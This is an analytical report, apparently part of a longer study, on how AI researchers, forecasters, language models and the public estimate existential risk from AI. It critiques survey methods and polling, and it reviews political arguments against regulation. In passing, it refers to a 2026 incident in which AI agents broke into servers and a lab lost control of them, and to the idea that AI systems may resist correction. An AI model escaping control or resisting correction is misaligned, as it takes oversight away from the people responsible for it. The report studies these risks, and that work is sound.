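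The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question ranged from 0% to 70%. The models chose loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of answers. The other options included malicious use, competition and failures within organisations.

The models' agreement is less impressive than agreement among 241 people who had investigated separately, because the models learned from much of the same text, which probably included the survey and its results. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Kauk thinks it unlikely that the models judged independently, and suggests that they repeat an average of what people have written, as modified by later training. He warns that they may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

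He also found that the typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models costing $0.03 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) to 13.2% for those costing $16. Price is a rough guide to capability, so more capable models may give higher estimates of the danger. When models reasoned for longer, the upper end of their range also rose, but their best estimate hardly changed.

Both results could easily come from models repeating what they were trained on. A larger model can retain more of the published debate, including its more alarming parts, and a model that writes longer answers has more room to mention bad outcomes. If the answers reflected models' knowledge of their own growing abilities, newer models should also give higher estimates. They did not, although their estimates were closer together. Kauk suggests testing whether models still give similar estimates when developers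 leave published figures out of the training data. Until somebody does that, the study is better evidence about what people have written than about what AI will do. It also adds to Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint, because anyone who asks a chatbot to estimate the risk may now receive a person's guess that looks like a calculation.

### The political case against alarm

*Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay by the investor Marc Andreessen, combined most of the political arguments. He described AI as mathematics and code that people own and control, with no will of its own, and called the fear of it a moral panic. He wrote that some of those asking for regulation were sincere, but that others were "bootleggers", companies that would profit from rules that kept out competitors. He thought the greatest risk was that China would win the race for AI. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*,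 published that October, he added that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. Trump's government had already named its AI plan *Winning the Race*. Some Democrats share the concern about growth. Newsom vetoed California's bill in 2024 partly because it might burden the state's AI companies and hinder innovation. He also thought it overlooked dangers from smaller models.

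The argument about incumbents has a sound economic basis. A compulsory audit costing $5 million is trivial for a company with revenue of $50 billion and ruinous for one with $10 million. But legislators can largely exempt small developers by applying a rule only above a very high level of computing power. The argument also concerns how the rules are designed, and would hold whether or not AI is dangerous.

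The race with China is a harder problem, because a country that slows down alone may let a rival take the lead. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that rivals can catch up within months, the lead is worth less than Trump suggests. The argument for racing also assumes that whoever builds advanced AI first will be able to control it. People who warn of the danger deny this, so the argument doesn't answer them unless it is combined with one of the technical arguments.

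Sceptics also often compare fears about AI to earlier scares. Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* lists nine, from Socrates' complaints about writing to fears about bicycles, radio and video games. The list shows that people often fear new technology too much, but it cannot show how often such fears are mistaken because it omits justified ones, such as those about leaded petrol and asbestos. Brianna Rosen, an Oxford researcher who once worked at the White House, argues in Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* that such comparisons give false comfort because AI differs in speed and scale. Some critics of the sceptics also rely on psychology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to people wanting it to be true, which is no better an argument than dismissing fears about AI as panic.

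Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more principled objection to drastic measures. Their May 2026 essay said a government needs a stronger justification when it acts before harm has occurred, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence clearly meets the first condition. But it is going through Congress, and if the fear is that a company will lose control of its own system, the company would be responsible. The objection therefore applies more strongly to emergency orders to stop misuse by outsiders than to a law on loss of control.

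By October the dispute had become more personal. In *AI #189*, Zvi complained that opponents were trying to stop concern from spreading mainly by attacking anyone connected with AI safety, especially effective altruists. He is a committed participant on the other side. A later section considers when such attacks have any force.

The July break-in weakened Andreessen's assurance that people control AI more than it weakened any other political argument. The break-in also made it harder to argue that self-policing is enough, though Trump kept to self-policing in the White House accord. The drawbacks of delay and the rivalry with China have not diminished, and a president who accepted everything in Christiano's lectures would still have to deal with both.

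## What AI researchers believe

Politicians weighing the danger of AI against the drawbacks of slowing it down often ask what the experts think, but the results of expert surveys differ. In some, AI researchers typically put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5%, and in others at 10%. Yet when a team in London asked thousands of researchers what worried them most about AI, hardly any mentioned existential risk. All such probability estimates are open to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that there is no reference class of similar past events to base them on. The surveys are therefore better evidence of what researchers believe than of how dangerous AI is, but they can still be used to test the claim that only a fringe takes the danger seriously.

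### Four surveys by AI Impacts

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley with ties to the AI safety community. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an earlier poll, sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Katja Grace, who has led all four AI Impacts surveys, instead writes to every author she can reach who has published in leading machine learning conferences and journals, so she does not have to decide who counts as an expert.

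Her best-known question is about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and Kauk later put it to language models. She also asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Most of the earlier figures in the table come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed report by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2024 figures come from the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

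| Survey taken | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% (asked only about "extremely bad" outcomes) | 2061 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

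AI Impacts published the December 2024 survey results in September 2026. It had sent 19,874 invitations to people who published in 2023 at one of six venues, and 2,052 replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts also asked two variants. Across all three versions, which 1,489 people answered, the mean was 18.2%. About 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%.

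These researchers disagreed on how to respond to AI risk. AI Impacts asked what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one, and 29% the current pace. Support for a much slower pace had grown from 5% to 9%. The researchers agreed far more about AI safety research, which 72% wanted society to prioritise more. That figure was 49% in 2016 and 69% in 2022, according to Grace (2022).

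Respondents also rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 83% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% gave that rating to authoritarian control, inequality, and dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% gave it to a powerful AI with badly set goals.

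Of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level machines were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Describing these researchers as either doomers or enthusiasts would therefore misrepresent many of them.

The most recent answers from researchers also date from 19 months before the Hugging Face break-in, so they cannot show how the events of 2026 affected expert opinion.

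### One set of answers, three headlines

Suppose that eleven researchers answer the question about extinction or disempowerment, and their answers, in order, are 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 15, 25, 50 and 80%. I have invented the numbers

 to resemble the real results. A journalist could accurately report them in three ways:

- "The typical researcher sees a 10% chance of catastrophe." This is the median, the answer of the sixth person out of eleven.
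- "On average, researchers put the chance at 18%." This is the mean, the sum of the answers divided by eleven.
- "Most researchers see at least a 10% chance." Six of the eleven, or 55%, gave 10% or more.

If the most worried person had answered 25% instead of 80%, the mean would have fallen to 13%, but the median and the share answering at least 10% would have stayed the same. If the person in the middle had answered 8% instead of 10%, the mean would hardly have changed, but the median would have fallen to 8% and the share answering at least 10% would have fallen to 45%.

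Reports on the 2023 survey have variously cited the median, the mean, and the share of respondents above a threshold. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, many news headlines reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That was the median answer to a question that also covered disempowerment, which the headlines left out. IFLScience wrongly called the 5% figure the "mean prediction"; the mean on that question was 16.2%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gave a mean of 14.4% for extinction risk within 100 years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race, reported that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

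The median answer best describes what a typical researcher believes. The mean is more useful for calculating an expected loss because it accounts for the possibility that the most worried researchers are right, but a few extreme answers can change it a lot.

The apparent trend also depends on whether one uses the median or the mean. Between 2023 and 2024 the median on the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people in the middle change their minds. Grace had already noticed in 2022 that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried in 2024, but not twice as worried.

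### The nine in ten who did not reply

Scientific American's article suggested that the 2023 survey may have exaggerated how worried researchers are. This would happen if people who worry about AI were keener to answer questions about its future.

In December 2024, about 10.3% of those invited to take the survey replied, and 51% of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Based on these numbers alone, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the nonrespondents would have given such an answer, to about 95%, if all of them would have.

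Neither extreme is plausible. Of every 100 respondents, 51 gave at least 10% and 49 gave less. If worried people were twice as likely to reply as others, correcting for this means halving the 51. The true share would then be 25.5 out of 74.5, or about 34%.

| Likelihood of replying among people who would give at least 10%, compared with everyone else | True share who would give at least 10% |
|---|---|
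| half as likely | 68% |
| equally likely | 51% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 41% |
| twice as likely | 34% |
| three times as likely | 26% |

The true share would be 26% only if about 20% of worried researchers and 7% of the others had replied. A commenter in the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* similarly calculated that a threefold difference in response rates would cut the share in the 2023 results from about 40% to 20%. The commenter thought such a large effect was implausible because the invitation had presented the survey as being about progress in AI.

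AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think the bias is small, all from the 2023 survey:

- The invitation did not mention risk. It described the topic as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid respondents, typically $50, to attract people with no special interest.
- About 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few left when they saw questions about extinction.
- Only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so AI safety researchers cannot have made up much more of the sample than that.
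- People who had thought about those impacts only a little or very little gave the same median as everyone else, 5%.
- Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply than average but gave higher estimates of the risk. Their absence would make the survey look less alarming, not more.

The best of this evidence comes from people who had given the subject little thought, because they are unlikely to have taken part in order to spread concern about AI. A rough calculation for 2024 supports the same conclusion. If 10.3% of the 2024 respondents were also deeply interested in the subject, and all of them gave at least a 10% chance, removing them would still leave about 45% of the remaining respondents at or above 10%.

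But everyone in these comparisons chose to reply. Someone who finds the subject silly may have deleted the email, and we can't learn that person's opinion from the people who replied. When AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part in 2024, only 12 used it. Two of them objected to the likely consequences of such research, such as drawing attention away from "systemic problems". The response rate had also fallen to 10% by then, so evidence from 2023 may not fully apply.

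AI Impacts says a response rate of about 10% is normal for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations, but many surveys with normal response rates may also be biased. It suggests paying some people much more than $50 and checking whether the extra respondents answer differently. That would be a better test for bias than any comparison among people who replied for the usual fee.

Worried researchers were probably not three times as likely to reply as others, but they could easily have been 1.5 times as likely. In that case, about four in ten researchers would give at least a 10% chance. The exact median is much less certain. If worried researchers were only 5% more likely to reply, the true share giving at least 10% would be just below half, so the median would be below 10%.

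### How wording changes the answers

In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave respondents one of three versions of a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction. The median answer was 5% for both the general version and the version limited to the next 100 years, but 10% for the version that asked specifically about humans being unable to control future AI. This is odd, because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any means. Naming a specific cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. The difference may also partly reflect answers clustering at 5% and 10%, so that a small shift in responses moved the median from one to the other.

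Wording has an even larger effect on predictions about timing. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better than people by 2042, but every occupation only by 2098. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues had found a similar gap in their earlier surveys and could not fully explain it.

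Researchers' forecasts also depended on whether they were asked for a year or a probability. Those who named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better than humans gave answers that implied a wait of 17 years. Those who gave probabilities for fixed dates implied a wait of 34 years. A politician who reads that researchers expect human-level machines in a certain year should therefore ask how the question was put.

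The most extreme example comes from a 2023 study of the public by Ezra Karger and colleagues. They gave one group examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts replies that, to its knowledge, nobody has repeated the result, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would more naturally round to 0% or 1% than to 5%. That is a reasonable defence of the median, but such rounding also means that many of the lowest answers could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

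Researchers also answer differently when the question doesn't mention existential risk. A University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, according to Portfolio.

The London team's result is compatible with AI Impacts' findings, because the team measured which risks were most on researchers' minds. A researcher can see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about deepfakes, which are already here. The London survey also had a response rate of only 4%, and AI Impacts notes that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Still, the survey is good evidence against the claim that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction.

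Grace also concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and she suspects many have permanent disempowerment or something similar in mind. The answers therefore don't fully support headlines about humanity being wiped out.

### Whether researchers know the arguments

Machine learning researchers may never have studied the case for existential risk. Severin Field investigated this in a survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025. He found that their beliefs formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Even so, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

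Many of the 111 AI experts in Field's survey did not know basic AI safety concepts. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the basis of the argument that AI systems may resist correction. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Knowing the arguments might make researchers worry more, as advocates of AI safety can claim, but worry could equally well lead to familiarity, since people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. The survey can't separate these explanations because its sample was small and not random.

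In August and September 2025, a research team interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading companies and universities about AI that automates AI research. Twenty of them considered such automation one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees largely agreed that AI agents would progress from assistants to autonomous developers, but disagreed about what would happen next. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies.

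That difference has at least two possible explanations. Company researchers can see unreleased models, so they may know something that academics do not. They have also chosen to work at companies that expect rapid progress, and they spend their days with people who share that expectation. METR later found that AI was accelerating Anthropic's work, so the first explanation has more support than it had in 2025, though the evidence comes from only one company.

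### Groups with a special interest in the danger

The highest risk estimates come from people who have chosen to spend time on the subject. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit of leaders in AI safety and related fields agreed to make their survey answers public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Their median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence was 2033.

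The people at the summit have probably thought about the danger for longer than almost anyone else. But someone who studied the arguments and concluded that the risk was one in a thousand would be unlikely to build a career on preventing it, and so would not be at the summit. The 25% figure helps show what the field's leaders believe, but it is weak evidence of what a neutral person would conclude after the same amount of study.

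People without expertise in AI can also give high estimates of existential risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a very similar question in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers had added a condition to the question, that AI development continues unimpeded. AI had also advanced for more than two years between the surveys. Any of these could have raised the estimates, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to self-selection.

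Public interviews with company staff have the same weakness. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has released conversations with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews show that some insiders hold these views, but not how common the views are among their colleagues.

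### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute compares experts with superforecasters, people selected for an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. In its 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, but their estimates hardly converged.

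Superforecasters are better than most people at judging probabilities, so their low estimate deserves some weight. However, they were worse than the specialists at predicting AI's progress. They expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025. Estimates of extinction risk depend partly on how capable the forecaster expects AI to become, so underestimating its progress may have lowered the superforecasters' estimate, though this doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

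The institute addressed this problem more directly in its expert panel of May and June 2026. The panel forecast a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress was slow and a 10% chance if it was rapid. Someone who thought both equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would arrive at 6%. Two people who agreed about how dangerous fast progress would be could therefore give very different overall estimates. The 10% is not comparable with AI Impacts' median, because a catastrophe need not mean extinction or permanent disempowerment.

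Superforecasters no longer appear to expect slower progress than the experts. In June 2026, the institute reported median dates for artificial general intelligence of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition required AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job.

Portfolio reported that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. For example, experts thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public thought 10%. The typical expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. Respondents to the surveys of public fear in the next section therefore mostly imagine a less capable technology than the experts do.

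Experts also disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 question on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the panel gave a probability of about 81% or more, while another quarter gave about 30% or less. If mathematicians confirm OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the lower forecasts will have proved far too low within about a year.

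### Whether researchers want to slow down

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The figure matches the results of an online survey of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October. In the fullest account, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down and 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, a total of 54.9%, while 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace.

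Only about one researcher in six chose a temporary pause, and "stopping" is a strong word for that. The sample is also small. Even if Cybernews had picked its respondents at random, the 95% confidence interval for the combined figure would run from about 45% to 65%, so the survey could not establish that a majority of researchers agreed. All respondents had contributed to papers on AI, including preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed). Neither Playtech nor Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* gives a response rate.

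This 55% is higher than the 34% who preferred slower progress in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024. The Hugging Face break-in may explain part of the difference, but the surveys also recruited different people and asked different questions. Cybernews asked what should happen to the most advanced systems, whereas AI Impacts asked which global pace would make people most optimistic. Tech Brew (2025) reported, from what appears to be the London survey, that four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it. Those opposed might still be happy with the current pace.

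The Cybernews respondents most often named misuse by people as the greatest AI risk of the next ten years (37.9%), followed by structural effects such as concentrated power (28.2%) and AI systems pursuing goals their designers did not intend (20.4%). Nearly two-thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but almost half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, which is close to AI Impacts' result, although the samples and questions differ.

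### Whether "the academy" has a view

Advocates often present these results as the view of the whole scientific community. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* claims a "broad consensus" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI pose a significant threat. That is more than the surveys support. A large share of machine learning researchers think the chance of such outcomes is too high to ignore, and most want more safety research, but they disagree about the size of the danger, its likeliest cause and the right pace of development. The claim that serious researchers dismiss the risk fits the evidence even less well.

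Even "AI researchers" is too broad a description of AI Impacts' sample. Frontier companies now publish less at the conferences Grace samples from, so their staff, who know the most about unreleased models, are probably underrepresented. The sample also includes many people who work on narrow technical problems and have no special knowledge of how advanced systems might behave. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting or the non-technical forces that shape AI's future.

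The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American AI society, surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report, which The Decoder covered. About three-quarters thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This result supports LeCun's doubts about present designs more than a low estimate of the danger.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 study of 272 international experts that used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, but it could also mean only a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane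 can cause, so the result is less alarming than it sounds beside the other surveys here. With practical safeguards, the experts still put five risks above 10%, including environmental harm and unemployment as well as dangerous capabilities and weapons.

None of these surveys randomly sampled universities as a whole, so nobody can infer from them what academics in general think about existential risk. That matters because machine learning covers only part of the question. A machine learning researcher may be well placed to judge whether training can fix a model's goals, but whether an AI could cripple a country's power supply, design a working pathogen or exploit a rivalry between states also depends on engineering, biology and political science. A computer scientist asked for one overall probability has to guess at all of these.

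Researchers have only recently begun to survey specialists in other fields about AI. In September 2026, Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* described a survey on how such officials weigh the risk of losing control of AI against the pressure to deploy it, and called the survey the first of its kind. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* had reported what foreign policy experts expect by 2035. They disagreed about most things, including how capable frontier AI will be, but almost all thought that governments were failing to keep pace with it. These experts know more than most people who submit papers to machine learning conferences about whether states could agree to slow down in time, although their expertise does not extend to whether a model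 would resist correction.

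## What the public believes and how much it cares

Members of Congress answer to voters. In the autumn of 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI might threaten humanity, but very few named it as the issue that would decide their vote.

### Four polls from September 2026

The London research company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, within days of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. These groups make up the 63% in most headlines.

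On 30 September, Quinnipiac University published a national poll of adults, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In it, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% had little or no concern.

Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Quinnipiac's total for concern about human survival was also 73%, but the two questions are very different. Someone who expects AI to cause nothing worse than fraud and unemployment could easily agree with the Reuters statement.

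CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more were worried that people would use the models to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

Public First put the same questions to more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries: Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. In each of the six, 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk and 22% to 33% saw a very low risk or none, according to a Ukrainian-language article, Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). On average, 12% thought humanity would almost certainly be destroyed, compared with 17% of Americans. All six countries are rich and Western, so the results don't measure opinion in countries such as India, China or Nigeria.

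### How 63% can also be 37%

Politico's 63% is the share of Americans who saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Without those who answered "moderate", the share is 37% (17% plus 20%), all of whom saw at least a significant risk. The other 63% called the risk moderate or smaller, or had no opinion, so an editor could also have written from the same answers that 63% of Americans do not see a significant risk.

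It is also unclear what people meant by "moderate", because Public First attached no numbers to its options. One person may have had a 2% chance in mind and another 40%. Many people who would call a 2% chance of rain negligible would call a 2% chance of everyone dying alarming. These answers therefore can't be compared with the researchers' median p(doom).

Being concerned about extinction is different from thinking it likely. A person who puts the chance at 1% can be very concerned, as Bengio is, and people can agree with Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" while believing very little. Yes-or-no questions leave out the middle. On 10 September YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect" (YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026)), and someone who put the chance at 5% could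 honestly have given either answer.

The share of people giving the strongest answers varies less between polls than the headline figures do. In Politico's poll, 37% saw at least a significant risk, and in Quinnipiac's, 38% were very concerned. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults on 9–13 October from a panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling, and 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The questions differ, so the similarity may be partly coincidence. Still, a reasonable summary is that somewhat over a third of Americans hold the fear strongly, and perhaps another third will agree to a milder version of it.

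The 17% who answered "almost certain" are harder to interpret. If they meant it literally, more than 40 million American adults are about as pessimistic as the leaders of MIRI, yet very few of them behave that way. Some probably chose the most extreme option to express dislike of AI.

### What people fear more than extinction

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. The CBS poll had a similar result. Loss of control, which most of the September warnings were about, is therefore the less common fear even among people who take AI risk seriously.

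The ABC poll asked about a longer list of dangers. These are the shares of Americans who saw a high risk of each:

| Possible consequence of AI's growth | Saw a "high risk", 9–13 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

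Extinction came last, as you would expect if people were judging likelihood. Hoes and Gilardi found a similar order in their experiments two years earlier. But hacking came first, after a summer of news about AI agents breaking into companies' servers. Most respondents were probably thinking of their bank accounts rather than an AI takeover.

Most people say they want control over AI when pollsters ask about it. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving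 trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control where AI went.

Americans have little trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% said they had no trust in them at all, 29% not much, and only 3% a lot. Yet about half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Many Americans must therefore think these executives are sincere about the danger but still not trust them to deal with it.

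### Whether the summer of 2026 changed minds

The Hugging Face break-in and the warnings that followed may explain the September figures. Testing this requires comparing answers to the same question from before and after those events, because a change of wording can easily move a result by 20 points.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has the best comparison on the end of humanity specifically. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) has a comparison for the environment, and TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) covers several long-running Pew Research Center questions.

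| Repeated question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September 2026 |
| The same, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September 2026 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |
| Highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment (AP-NORC) | 41% in 2025 | 53% in 2026 |
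| AI will lead to fewer jobs (Pew) | 64% in 2024 | 71% in 2026 |
| More concerned than excited about AI, adults under 30 (Pew) | 31% in 2021 | 55% in 2026 |

Most of these rises happened over several years, and the questions about jobs and the environment are not about rogue agents. Only two of the repeated questions measure change over just the summer or part of it. Reuters and Ipsos found a three-point increase between August and September, to the highest level since they began asking in March. But if the August sample was about as large as September's, chance alone could produce a difference of almost four points. The August poll also came after OpenAI had disclosed the break-in, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of September's resignations and essays.

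Public expectations about AI's effect on daily life barely changed over six unusually eventful months for AI risk. In September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which the pollster described as little changed from its poll of 30 March.

General unease about AI was thus already high before the summer. Fear of extinction may have changed differently, since a laboratory losing control of its agents could increase that fear without changing a person's view of chatbots at work. Worry among liberals rose by 19 points between 2023 and September 2026, but YouGov's two readings cannot show whether the rise was gradual or happened within a few weeks. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported growing worry in Britain after the September warnings, though about AI's impact in general.

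### How much the issue weighs with people

Even before the events of 2026, what people said about AI when asked differed from what they brought up themselves. Researchers estimated in 2023 that 72% of American adults worried about AI little or not at all in their daily lives. When a British survey asked people to name likely causes of human extinction without showing them a list, 9% named AI.

Pollsters found the same contrast repeatedly before the midterms. On 6–12 July, before the break-in became public, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters an open-ended question about which issue they most wanted to hear candidates for Congress discuss. The most common answers were the economy in its various forms (29%) and government ethics (9%). Fewer than 4% named AI.

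In another Pew survey in October, 44% of registered voters called "artificial intelligence" very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. AI ranked 11th of the 16 issues listed, between gun policy and the size of the federal government (Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026)).

AI and data centres ranked tenth of the 11 issues in a Gallup telephone poll of 1,057 registered voters on 1–19 October, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). The economy, healthcare and the war in Iran led the list, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* reported that half of voters called the economy extremely important and half said the same of healthcare, compared with 29% for climate change,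 which came last. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also cited an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena in which under 1% of the electorate called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress.

In NBC's election-day exit poll, however, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor. The results seem to conflict because the pollsters asked different questions.

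| What voters had to do | When | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Name one issue in their own words (Pew) | 6–12 July | not among answers given by 4% or more |
| Give the most important issue in their vote (*New York Times*/Siena) | October | under 1%, including data centres |
| Rate 11 issues (Gallup) | 1–19 October | 10th, including data centres |
| Rate 16 issues (Pew) | October | 44% "very important", 11th |
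| Say whether AI and data centres were a factor (NBC exit poll) | 3 November | over half "crucial" or "major" |

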